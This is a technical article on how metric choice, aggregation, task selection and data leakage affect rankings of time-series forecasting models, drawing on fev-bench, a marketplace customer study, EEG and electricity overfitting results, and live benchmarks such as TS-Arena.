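fev-bench is a useful example because it reports both a rank-based summary and a geometric mean. Shchur and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, released it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It has 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 datasets. Energy supplies 26 of the datasets, retail and cloud computing 20 each, and economics, health, transport and nature the rest. In 46 tasks the models also receive covariates, which are related data such as weather, prices or promotions.

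The benchmark averages MASE over all the series and forecast origins within a task, then gives every task the same weight, 1% of the final result, whatever its size. One task covers daily sales of products at Walmart stores, with 30,490 series and a horizon of 28 days, which makes more than 850,000 forecasts. Another covers a single series of hourly electricity prices, with 20 origins and a horizon of 24 hours, which makes 480.

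The first summary is the win rate, in which a tie counts as half a win. The second is the skill score, which measures how much lower a model's error is than that of the seasonal naive forecast:

skill score = 1 − exp[ (1/R) Σ ln( clip(Eᵣ / Bᵣ) ) ]

Here R is the number of tasks, Eᵣ is the model's MASE on task r and Bᵣ is the seasonal naive forecast's. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and higher scores are better. The top model, Chronos-2, has a skill score of 35.5%, so its typical error is 64.5% of the baseline's.

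The clip function raises ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers ratios above 100 to 100. This prevents one perfect task from making the whole geometric mean zero. A single perfect task can then lower the geometric mean by at most 4.5%, and a single catastrophic one can raise it by at most 4.7%. However, if some ratios reach the limits, the order of the models can depend on the baseline.

If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark substitutes the score of the baseline, a seasonal naive forecast. This rule is simple, but it gives a crash a better score than a completed forecast that is worse than the baseline. The classical ensemble, which combines several statistical methods, failed on four tasks, so 4% of its result comes from the baseline. The benchmark also replaces scores on tasks whose data a model saw in training, which a later section discusses.

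### The same forecasts in different orders

Shchur and colleagues score point forecasts by MASE and probability forecasts by the quantile loss mentioned earlier, which they call scaled quantile loss (SQL). The table shows their results for 12 of the 21 models. The first eight are pretrained, so they forecast new series without further training. CatBoost, which combines decision trees, and TFT, a neural network, are trained on each task's data.

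| Model | Win rate, MASE | Skill score, MASE | Win rate, SQL | Skill score, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 27.8% | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 28.2% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 62.4% | 27.2% | 67.4% | 39.3% |
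| Chronos-Bolt | 61.3% | 26.5% | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| CatBoost | 52.4% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| Classical ensemble | 47.7% | 16.4% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| TFT | 45.7% | 20.5% | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Chronos-2 is best on every column by a wide margin, but the order of the models behind it depends on whether they are ranked by win rate or skill score. Toto-1.0 is from the software company Datadog, and TabPFN-TS is an adaptation of a model for tables of data. Toto has a higher MASE win rate than TabPFN-TS (66.6% against 63.9%) but a lower skill score (28.2% against 29.8%), which means its errors are about 2% larger on geometric average. FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS rank fourth, fifth and sixth by win rate, and sixth, fifth and fourth by skill score.

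This happens when one model wins more often but by smaller margins. Suppose Toto's error were 5% lower than TabPFN-TS's on seven tasks out of ten, and TabPFN-TS's were 30% lower than Toto's on the other three. Toto would win 70% of the tasks, but the geometric mean of its errors would be 7% higher. The real pattern may be similar, because TabPFN-TS can use covariates whose future values are known, such as planned promotions, and Toto can't. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, using covariates raised TabPFN-TS's SQL skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%.

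The gap between the two summaries can be much wider. In the results for 14 models, the classical method AutoETS had a higher SQL win rate than the seasonal naive forecast (35.8% against 21.7%), but its failures were large enough to make it worse on geometric average, with a skill score of −26.8%.

Changing the metric from MASE to SQL affects the top eight less than changing the summary from win rate to skill score does. Their order by win rate is the same under both metrics, and their order by skill score differs only in that TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 swap places. The metric matters more further down the ranking, where CatBoost beats TFT on both summaries under MASE but loses to it on both under SQL. SQL measures the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates as well as its central forecast, so a model's rank can change a lot between the two metrics.

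The comparison doesn't show what would happen with pooled ND, because MASE and SQL weight the series in a task the same way. Pooled ND gives more weight to larger series, as does weighted quantile loss (WQL), its counterpart for probability forecasts. *Chronos-2* (2026), a paper on the leading model, uses SQL on fev-bench but WQL on two other benchmarks, following each benchmark's rules. Large series therefore count for more in a model's results on those two benchmarks than in its fev-bench results.

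### How much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks

A different set of 100 tasks would give somewhat different scores. Shchur and colleagues estimate how much the scores would vary with a bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recompute the comparison between two models. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They count the difference as significant if the range for the win rate of one model over another excludes 50%, or if the range for the skill score excludes 0.

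With 100 tasks, one model must beat another on about 60 before the range excludes 50%. In the SQL results, Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of every other model, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap so much that either could be second on another set of tasks. Their 0.2-point gap in MASE skill score is therefore no reason to prefer either.

The method probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the tasks as independent. Four tasks use the same electricity-transformer data at different sampling rates, and another four use the same Texas power grid data at different sampling rates. A model that suits either dataset is likely to do well on all four of its versions.

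Some kinds of data also have more tasks than others. To test whether this affects the rankings, Shchur and colleagues recomputed the SQL results with equal weight for each of the seven domains, and then for each range of sampling rates, such as hourly or weekly. They describe the rankings as nearly identical, which is true of the top four by win rate. But with equal weight for each range of sampling rates, TabPFN-TS overtakes Toto on win rate (70.6% against 69.1%), and the classical ensemble moves from six points behind TFT to seven points ahead. Readers who forecast mainly monthly or yearly data may therefore need a different ranking from the leaderboard's main one.

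### One company's total and its 1,887 customers

Besides the number of datasets, the evaluator's choice of what counts as one series can affect a ranking. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested this at their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. They forecast the monthly value of completed work six months ahead, using data from January 2021 to July 2026. Of 5,779 customers, 1,887 had enough history to score.

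The study compares 24 forecasting methods and a plain seasonal naive reference. One of the 24 is the method the company uses, which takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. Islam and Mohammed ranked the methods on the market total and then on individual customers.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Metric | ND | Mean RMSSE |
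| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Company's method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Company's method, same 19 methods and 8 origins | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |

In the last row, the methods and dates are the same, and the company's method still drops 15 places. The metric explains little of the change, since the company's method moved only from second to first when Islam and Mohammed re-scored the total with RMSSE. The weighting of customers doesn't explain it either, since weighting each customer by its average spending only moves the method from 23rd to 20th.

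This is because customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. The total is a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast, and repeating last year's pattern works well. A single customer's spending last March is much less useful for predicting their spending this March.

Islam and Mohammed also grouped the customers by size and ranked the same 19 methods on the groups' totals. The company's method fell quickly in the ranking as the groups became smaller.

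| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank by median ND | Rank by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Most of the fall in rank comes with the first split, when each group still has more than a thousand customers. With random groups the fall is more gradual (2nd, 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th by median ND), because each group contains some of the large customers. The first row also shows that the ranking on the total is not very stable. RMSSE puts the company's method fifth here, although the earlier check put it first, and each ranking uses at most about two dozen forecasts of one series.

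Sample size also affects the significance tests. Islam and Mohammed used the Diebold–Mariano test on 126 monthly errors for the total and 66,068 for the customers. With only 126 errors, the test could easily miss a real difference, so finding no method significantly better is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. With 66,068, it can detect differences too small to matter. Errors in the same month are also related, because one shock can affect thousands of customers. As a check, the researchers averaged the errors over customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the company's.

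On the same customer forecasts, LightGBM has a lower mean RMSSE than the company's own method (0.908 against 1.090) and a lower RMSSE in 65% of cases, but its pooled absolute error is significantly higher. RMSSE gives each customer's forecasts a comparable weight, whereas a few large accounts can dominate a pooled error, so LightGBM probably did worse on some of those accounts. The company would prefer LightGBM if it wanted good forecasts for most customers, and its own method if it cared about each dollar of error equally.

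Using different divisors for different methods can also distort a comparison, as happened in this study. The researchers tested a rule that, for each customer, averages the forecasts of the three methods with the best past scores. The rule first looked much worse than the company's method because they had divided its root mean squared error by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error instead of its root mean squared error, the larger divisor used for every other method. With the right divisor, the rule's RMSSE was 23.5% lower than that of the company's method.

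The main ranking uses one firm's private data, so nobody outside the firm can reproduce it. However, Islam and Mohammed ran the same procedure on Walmart's public M5 data with seven simple methods. One of these, similar to the company's method, ranked first on the market total and last on the individual products in each store. When Islam and Mohammed added five pretrained models, it ranked second of 12 on the total and again last on the products. On Australian tourism data, it ranked first of seven nationally and last on the 304 regional series, but only one other method was significantly better there. Those regional series are already fairly smooth, so adding them up cancels less noise.

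### When the choice of metric makes little difference

Other studies find that the metric rarely matters. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small differences in how measures rank methods on average. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) cites earlier work for the view that most metrics agree on the best model when the sample is large enough.

Their own experiment scored 24 methods by SMAPE on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, 95% of them from the M4 competition, and summarised those scores in different ways. N-HiTS, a neural network, had the lowest average error, both over all the series and over the 10% of series on which each method did worst. The ranking of the other methods depended on the summary. AutoETS came second on the plain average but did comparatively badly on its worst series, while LightGBM did poorly on the plain average but came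 second on the worst series. On the series where the seasonal naive forecast did worst, simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error, although N-HiTS was still best in the worst cases.

Most of the methods had average scores between 0.05 and 0.07. When Cerqueira and colleagues counted any two scores within 10% of each other as a draw, N-HiTS and AutoETS drew on a substantial share of the series. Methods this close can easily change rank without any important difference in accuracy.

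*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) used simulated data and found wider gaps between models and closer agreement between metrics. It compared 24 methods on 135 chaotic systems, such as simplified models of the weather, using 17 metrics, including RMSE, correlation and measures of shared information. The main results use SMAPE, partly because it correlates with the other metrics. The best models made useful forecasts for about 14 Lyapunov times, a unit of time based on how quickly small errors grow in a chaotic system. This figure changes little with the definition of a useful forecast, from 13.9 if the forecast fails when SMAPE reaches 0.25 to 15 if it fails when the accumulated error first doubles.

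Different metrics tend to rank methods the same way on chaotic simulations because the strong and weak methods are far apart in accuracy. Once a weak method drifts away from the true path, its error is large on almost any metric. The simulations also have no random shocks, so for a model that knows the system the future is a single path rather than a range of outcomes. The mean and median are then the same, so metrics that reward different forecasts of a skewed distribution are less likely to rank the methods differently.

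The marketplace study shows both situations in one set of results. The table gives the best method for individual customers under each of five summaries of the same forecasts. TimesFM 2.5 and FlowState are pretrained models, DeepAR is a neural network trained on all the customers, and IMAPA is a classical method for intermittent demand.

| Summary | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR | 0.806 |
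| Median RMSSE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.519 |
| Mean MASE | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.926 |
| Average rank among 25 | IMAPA | 10.33 |
| Share of forecasts with a lower RMSSE than the company's method | FlowState | 76% |

Four methods could be ranked first, and the gaps between them are tiny. DeepAR's mean MASE is 0.932, less than 1% above TimesFM 2.5's, but DeepAR was scored on about 10% fewer forecasts because it needs a longer history. The best method also varies with the type of customer. N-HiTS has the lowest RMSSE for customers who buy steadily, DeepAR for two groups who buy irregular amounts, and IMAPA for those who buy occasionally in fairly even amounts.

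The company's own method, by contrast, ranks 22nd or 23rd of 25 by mean RMSSE, median RMSSE, mean MASE and average rank. Its mean RMSSE is 35% higher than DeepAR's, and switching among these four measures does not close that gap. Scoring the market total instead of the customers does close it, because that changes the series being forecast, not just how the errors are measured.

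## Can these metrics show that a model has overfitted?

Error metrics can suggest that a model has overfitted, but they can't prove it. The usual check is to compare the model's error on its training data with its error on held-out data. If the held-out error is much higher, the model may have learned details of the training data that don't recur elsewhere. But the held-out error can also rise because the held-out series are larger or harder to forecast. It can be misleadingly low if the model was trained on the test data, which is a growing problem with pretrained models.

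### The overfitting gap and the size of the data

The overfitting gap is the difference between the held-out error and the training error, or the ratio of the held-out error to the training error. The ratio is easier to compare across metrics because it has no units. A ratio of 1 means that the model does as well on new data as on its training data. A ratio slightly above 1 is normal, since training works by lowering the training error. The clearest sign of overfitting is a held-out error that starts to rise during training while the training error keeps falling. Early stopping ends training around that point.

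The ratio is only meaningful if an error of a given size is equally bad in both sets. This often fails when the sets hold different people, products or periods. Write A for the average absolute actual value in a set. ND is MAE/A in each set, so dividing the test ND by the training ND gives

ND gap = MAE gap × (A in the training data / A in the test data)

The two gaps are equal only if the training and test values have the same average size. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day during training and 200 a day during the test period, and every forecast is 10% too high in both periods.

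| | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily sales | 100 | 200 | |
| MSE | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| MAE | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| ND | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| SMAPE | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1 |

The MAE doubles only because sales doubled. ND corrects for that, giving a gap of 2 × 100/200 = 1. MASE and standardised MAE would still give a gap of 2, because both divide the training and test errors by the same number from the training data.

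ND corrects properly for a change in scale only if errors grow in proportion to the series, which they often don't. Suppose customers arrive independently at random, averaging 100 a day in training and 400 a day in the test period, and a forecaster predicts the true average each time. These forecasts are the best possible in both periods, and they miss by about 8 customers a day in training and 16 in the test period. The test MAE is twice the training MAE, which looks like overfitting, while the test ND is half the training ND, which looks like a model that does better on new data.

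### Brain recordings and household electricity

Johansson and colleagues' privacy study is a useful test of this arithmetic because it reports all four metrics on training, validation and test sets, with different people in each. The EEG data are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from Temple University Hospital, taken 250 times a second from three electrodes at the front of the head. The electricity data are hourly readings from Portuguese households. The 20-step forecasts cover 80 milliseconds of brain activity or 20 hours of electricity use.

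Johansson and colleagues trained two neural networks on each dataset. The LSTM is an established design that reads a series step by step, and N-HiTS is a newer one that combines forecasts at several time resolutions. Training ended after 50 passes through the data, or earlier if the validation error had not improved for three passes. They repeated the experiment five times, each time drawing a new sample of 100 from the 300 patients or 370 households.

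The table shows each test error divided by the training error. The ratios come from errors averaged over the five runs, so they may differ somewhat from the average of the five runs' individual ratios.

| Data and model | MSE gap | MAE gap | SMAPE gap | ND gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, LSTM | 6.2 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| EEG, N-HiTS | 3.2 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Electricity, LSTM | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
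| Electricity, N-HiTS | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.40 |

For the LSTM on EEG data, the gap ranges from 1.15 to 6.2, depending on the metric. Part of this range arises because MSE squares the errors, so its gap is comparable with the others only after taking the square root, which gives 2.5. That is still well above the MAE gap of 1.80, so the LSTM probably made some very large errors on the new patients. For N-HiTS, the square root of the MSE gap is 1.8, the same as its MAE gap.

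ND is MAE divided by the mean absolute value of the data, so dividing MAE by ND recovers that mean, which the paper doesn't report. For the electricity LSTM, it is 65.8/0.0984 = 669 for the training households and 73.8/0.123 = 600 for the test households. The test households used about 10% less electricity, which kept their MAE lower than it would otherwise have been. MAE is therefore only 12% higher on the test households, while ND is 25% higher (1.12 × 669/600 = 1.25).

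In the EEG data, the test signals were about 12% larger than the training signals, so MAE overstates the gap between training and test error relative to ND (a test-to-training ratio of 1.80 against 1.61). The N-HiTS errors imply the same signal sizes to within about 1%, as expected, since the size of the data doesn't depend on the model.

On the EEG data, which model has the larger gap also depends on the metric. The LSTM has the larger gap by MSE and N-HiTS by SMAPE, while the two gaps are almost equal by MAE and ND. On the electricity data, N-HiTS has both the larger gap and the lower test error on every metric, with a test ND of 0.102 against 0.123 for the LSTM. N-HiTS is therefore the better choice for forecasting new households, despite its larger gap.

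### Are SMAPE and ND better at showing overfitting?

Johansson and colleagues recommend SMAPE and ND as more informative about overfitting than MSE and MAE, because people differ so much from one another. They also report that SMAPE and ND vary less from run to run. To test this second claim, we divided the standard deviation over the five runs by the average, and the table shows the results.

| Data and model | Set | MAE | SMAPE | ND |
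|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, LSTM | Training | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| EEG, LSTM | Test | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| EEG, N-HiTS | Training | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| EEG, N-HiTS | Test | 15% | 2% | 9% |
| Electricity, LSTM | Training | 20% | 29% | 18% |
| Electricity, LSTM | Test | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | Training | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | Test | 18% | 14% | 14% |

SMAPE and ND vary less than MAE on all the test sets. But SMAPE varies much more than MAE on the electricity training sets, and measuring an overfitting gap requires both training and test errors. All of these figures are rough, because a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain.

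A metric can also be stable without being sensitive to overfitting, as it would be if it gave every model a score of 0.5. SMAPE has some of this problem because it can't exceed 1, which compresses the gap between training and test scores when errors are large. If the actual value is always 100, and a model forecasts 200 on the training data and 400 on the test data, its MAE and ND triple but its SMAPE rises only from 0.33 to 0.60. This may be why SMAPE has the smallest gap on the EEG data, where readings often cross zero and any forecast with the wrong sign scores 1.

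The privacy attacks in the same paper offer more direct evidence, because they used several error measures to detect whether a model had trained on a given stretch of data. SMAPE was typically among the weakest measures in one of the main attacks. A rescaled version of SMAPE with no upper limit tended to do better when the attacker had no access to the data in question. The paper did not test ND in this way.

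The paper also concludes that early stopping prevented overfitting, because the gaps were similar for both networks. This doesn't follow, since two models can overfit to the same degree. On the EEG data, both networks had an ND about 60% higher for new patients than for training patients. Some of that increase is probably unavoidable, because brain signals differ a great deal between people. Training the same networks without early stopping would show how much difference it made. A modest average gap doesn't rule out memorisation. In one setting, the attacks on N-HiTS identified every EEG patient in the training set with no false alarms.

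### Better checks than a raw gap

The simplest improvement is to score the same naive forecast on both sets. A naive forecast has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit, and any difference between its two errors comes from the data. Dividing the model's gap by the naive forecast's gap removes that difference:

adjusted gap = model's MAE gap / naive forecast's MAE gap

In the example of randomly arriving customers, repeating the previous day's number misses by about 11.3 customers a day in training and 22.6 in the test period. The naive gap and the model's gap are both 2, so the adjusted gap is 1, as it should be for a forecaster that could not do better. This adjustment needs no new metric, because it compares the model's relative MAE on the two sets. Johansson and colleagues report errors only for the two networks, so readers can't apply it to their results.

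An adjusted gap well above 1 doesn't prove that a model has memorised its training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models trained on the raw values of a steadily rising series failed because they could barely forecast above the highest value in their training data. Stopping training earlier would not fix this, but training on the changes from one step to the next does, and their models then produced forecasts close to the naive one. If a gap disappears after this change, the range of the data caused it.

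It also helps to compute the gap, the ratio of test error to training error, for each series. Suppose 90 products sell 9,900 units a day in total and ten slow sellers sell only 100. In training, a model has an ND of 0.10 on both groups. On new data its ND is still 0.10 on the 90 products but 1.0 on the slow sellers, whose training sales it had memorised. The pooled ND rises only from 0.10 to 0.109, a gap of 1.09, although the gap is 10 for each slow seller.

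When each person appears in only one set, a single model cannot give per-series gaps. An evaluator can instead train several models on different groups of people, so that each person's data is used to train some models but not others. The gap for one person is the error of the models that never saw that person's data divided by the error of the models that did. Both errors are measured on the same data, so the average size cancels and MAE and ND give the same gap. Johansson and colleagues' strongest attacks use this idea, with 64 extra models trained for comparison. A researcher who only wants to check for overfitting could manage with about five, though even that multiplies the computation needed for training.

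A held-out set from the same months as the training data shares its weather and holidays, so a low error there doesn't show that the model will do well next year. Scoring both the model and a naive forecast on several successive later periods shows whether the model's advantage lasts.

The way a researcher cuts a series into windows can also hide overfitting. Johansson and colleagues' windows start one step apart, so neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 values. If a researcher assigned such windows to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test window would have a near-copy in the training set. A model that had memorised the training set would then show hardly any gap between training and test error, whatever the metric. Splitting by person, as Johansson and colleagues did, or by time avoids this. Hewamalage and colleagues warn of a related danger in rolling-origin evaluation,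 where the test values of one round become training data for the next. This is legitimate only if each round's model has seen no data from after its own forecast origin.

### Overfitting to the validation data

A model can also overfit to data it never trained on, if a researcher uses those data to choose its settings. For example, 100 equally good versions of a model might each have a true error of 10. If the validation set is small, their measured errors might vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, and the lowest of the 100 will be about 7.5. On the test set, that version's error returns to about 10. The ratio of test error to validation error is then 1.33, which has nothing to do with the training data or with scale. Averaging over ten independent validation sets reduces the effect of chance, and the lowest measured error is then about 9.2.

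In one real example, Schötz, White and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems*, compared many methods on 133 simulated chaotic systems, the same collection that Gilpin had used earlier. They scored forecasts with a metric that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 and doesn't depend on the scale or level of the data. For each system, they chose a method's settings on one validation series and tested the method on another series from the same equations.

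Schötz and colleagues tried almost 290 combinations of settings per system for the Echo State Network, a type of neural network. The network's median error was 0.0040 on the validation data and 0.030 on the test data, about 7.5 times as high. Differences in scale can't explain the gap, because the validation and test series came from the same systems and the metric is scale-free. They attribute the gap to the large number of settings and the scarce validation data. The effect was smaller in their second collection, where each system had ten validation series.

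Tuning still improved the forecasts, despite the gap between validation and test error. A nearly identical network in Gilpin's study, with only one setting tuned, had a median error of 0.79 on the same collection, far worse than the more heavily tuned network's error on the test data. But a researcher who reported the validation score would have made the tuned network look several times more accurate than it was.

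Repetition also matters for the final test. In the second collection, Schötz and colleagues tested every method on 100 separate series per system and found that the ranking was stable, apart from swaps between neighbouring methods. With only ten series, they could hardly tell most of the methods apart.

Researchers can overfit to a public benchmark in the same way, by trying many versions of a model and publishing the one with the best test score. Choosing which datasets to report has a similar effect. In a 2025 study by Roque and colleagues, picking just four test datasets could make 46% of the models look like the best one.

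### When the test data were in the training data

Pretrained models have a more serious problem, because their developers train them on large public data collections that other researchers use as tests. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, identified 401 datasets used for 22 published models. Only 6% had never been in any model's training data. For example, a dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer and to test Chronos and TimesFM on unseen data.

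Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because datasets circulate under several names and in several units. The Elecdemand dataset, in a widely used archive, is part of the Australian electricity data divided by 1,000. The Portuguese electricity data that Johansson and colleagues used appear as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. A model can still benefit from an overlap when the data have been rescaled, because many models normalise their inputs. Meyer and colleagues report documented cases in which leaked test data improved scores by more than 50%.

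Information about the test period can also leak through other series. In a 2024 experiment, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast the number of passengers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on data about buses, roads and trains, but not the metro. The MAE was 439 when the training data ended before the test period and 248 when they continued through it, because the same events affect all forms of transport.

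Meyer and colleagues found a weaker effect in a more realistic setting. They trained two versions of a small network on 484 series and tested them on the S&P 500, a US share index excluded from training. The first version's training data for seven other share indices ended in December 2019, while the second's included the 2020 pandemic crash. Up to the beginning of May 2020, the second version had an average MAE of about 190, against 217 for the first, and it did better in eight runs out of ten. After that the two were almost equal (108.3 and 108.7). One crash and ten runs are too few to establish how large the effect is in general, and Meyer and colleagues say that its size in full-scale pretrained models is unknown.

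No error metric can detect leakage by itself, because a low error may mean either that the model has seen the data or that the series is easy to forecast. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSFMAudit* that a model can have a very low error on a smooth seasonal series it has never seen. The gap between training and test error, the usual sign of overfitting, doesn't reveal leakage either, because leaked test data are in effect training data and the gap shrinks.

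Li and colleagues therefore look at how a model learns. They train it a little further on the suspect dataset and record how quickly the error falls and how far its parameters move. A model that has already seen the data tends to improve quickly with only small parameter changes. An easy dataset can produce the same pattern, so they run the same test on similar models that have not seen the data and compare the results. They measure the fall in error as a percentage, which removes the scale of the data.

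In tests on six pretrained models and 187 datasets, the method detected leakage more reliably than ten methods adapted from research on language models. But the researchers couldn't be certain what data each model was trained on, and relied on its developers' documentation. The results therefore show that the method agrees with the documentation, which may be incomplete. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which companies often don't release.

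### Asking developers to report leaks

The benchmark fev-bench instead requires anyone who submits a pretrained model to state, for each of its 100 tasks, whether any part of the dataset was in the model's training data. Shchur and colleagues regard this as the only practical option for a public benchmark, because automatic detection is still an open research problem. The reported overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, 8% each for FlowState and Toto, 1% for TiRex and none for Chronos-2.

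When a developer reports an overlap, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt. When the benchmark first appeared, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest model that had no overlap and took no related data as input. Dropping the task only for the model with the overlap would mean scoring models on different sets of tasks, and dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark as more overlaps were reported.

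The substitution pulls a model's result towards that of Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-2.5's average error is 5.0% lower than Chronos-Bolt's over all 100 tasks, but ten of its scores are copied from Chronos-Bolt, so its error on the other 90 is about 5.6% lower. A model weaker than Chronos-Bolt benefits from the rule, so its developer could gain by reporting an overlap that doesn't exist. The effect on the published ranking seems small. Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0, dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had an overlap, and found that the remaining models stayed in the same order.

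The rule doesn't catch developers who are dishonest or who don't recognise a renamed dataset. Training on hourly data and testing on daily totals of the same data also doesn't count as leakage on fev-bench. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should, because the two versions rise and fall together.

### Forecasting before the outcome exists

Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements for a clean test: the test data must be new, and all of them must be later than the training data of every model in the comparison. The second requirement rules out leaks through related series, such as the buses in Madrid. Live benchmarks meet both requirements by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no model can have trained on them, and scoring the forecasts when the outcomes arrive.

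*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this with activity on the software site GitHub, such as the number of new stars and reported issues for 400 popular projects. In a snapshot from February 2026, four pretrained models ranked first to fourth. The platform updates daily, so it can show whether that lead lasts.

*TS-Arena* (2026) covers 186 series of electricity prices, demand and generation. A model receives the last 1,000 values of each series and must submit its forecast for the next one or three days before the next value appears. For quarter-hourly data, the model has 14 minutes to do this.

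The platform's first published results are not live in this sense, because its developers filled the leaderboard by running the models on data from 2025, starting each one from its release date. This keeps the test data out of the training data, but the outcomes were already known when the models made their forecasts. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a comparison of forecasts of the carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, draws the same distinction about its own test. When the outcomes are already known, a researcher can adjust a model's settings after seeing the scores. *TS-Arena* limits this risk by running every model with the settings recommended by that model's developers.

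Live scores again cover different periods, because models join at different times, as Wen and colleagues note about their own benchmark. On *TS-Arena*, TiRex has the lowest average MASE (0.682), but Chronos-2 (0.732) has the highest Elo rating. The platform's developers suggest that larger models win more often but sometimes miss by more. Another possible reason is that TiRex's average covers 3,319 rounds starting at the end of May and Chronos-2's only 1,488 rounds starting in mid-October, so the averages cover different seasons. The Elo ratings avoid this by comparing two models only on rounds that both entered, but the uncertainty ranges of the leading models overlap.

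Live evaluation is also slow. Shchur and colleagues object that researchers may wait months for the outcomes, which makes it a poor tool for developing models. They see it as a complement to fixed benchmarks. *TS-Arena* compromises by publishing an archive of past data and forecasts, which it updates every quarter. Developers can train on the archive as soon as it is public, so each snapshot is a clean test only for models whose training data end before the snapshot begins.
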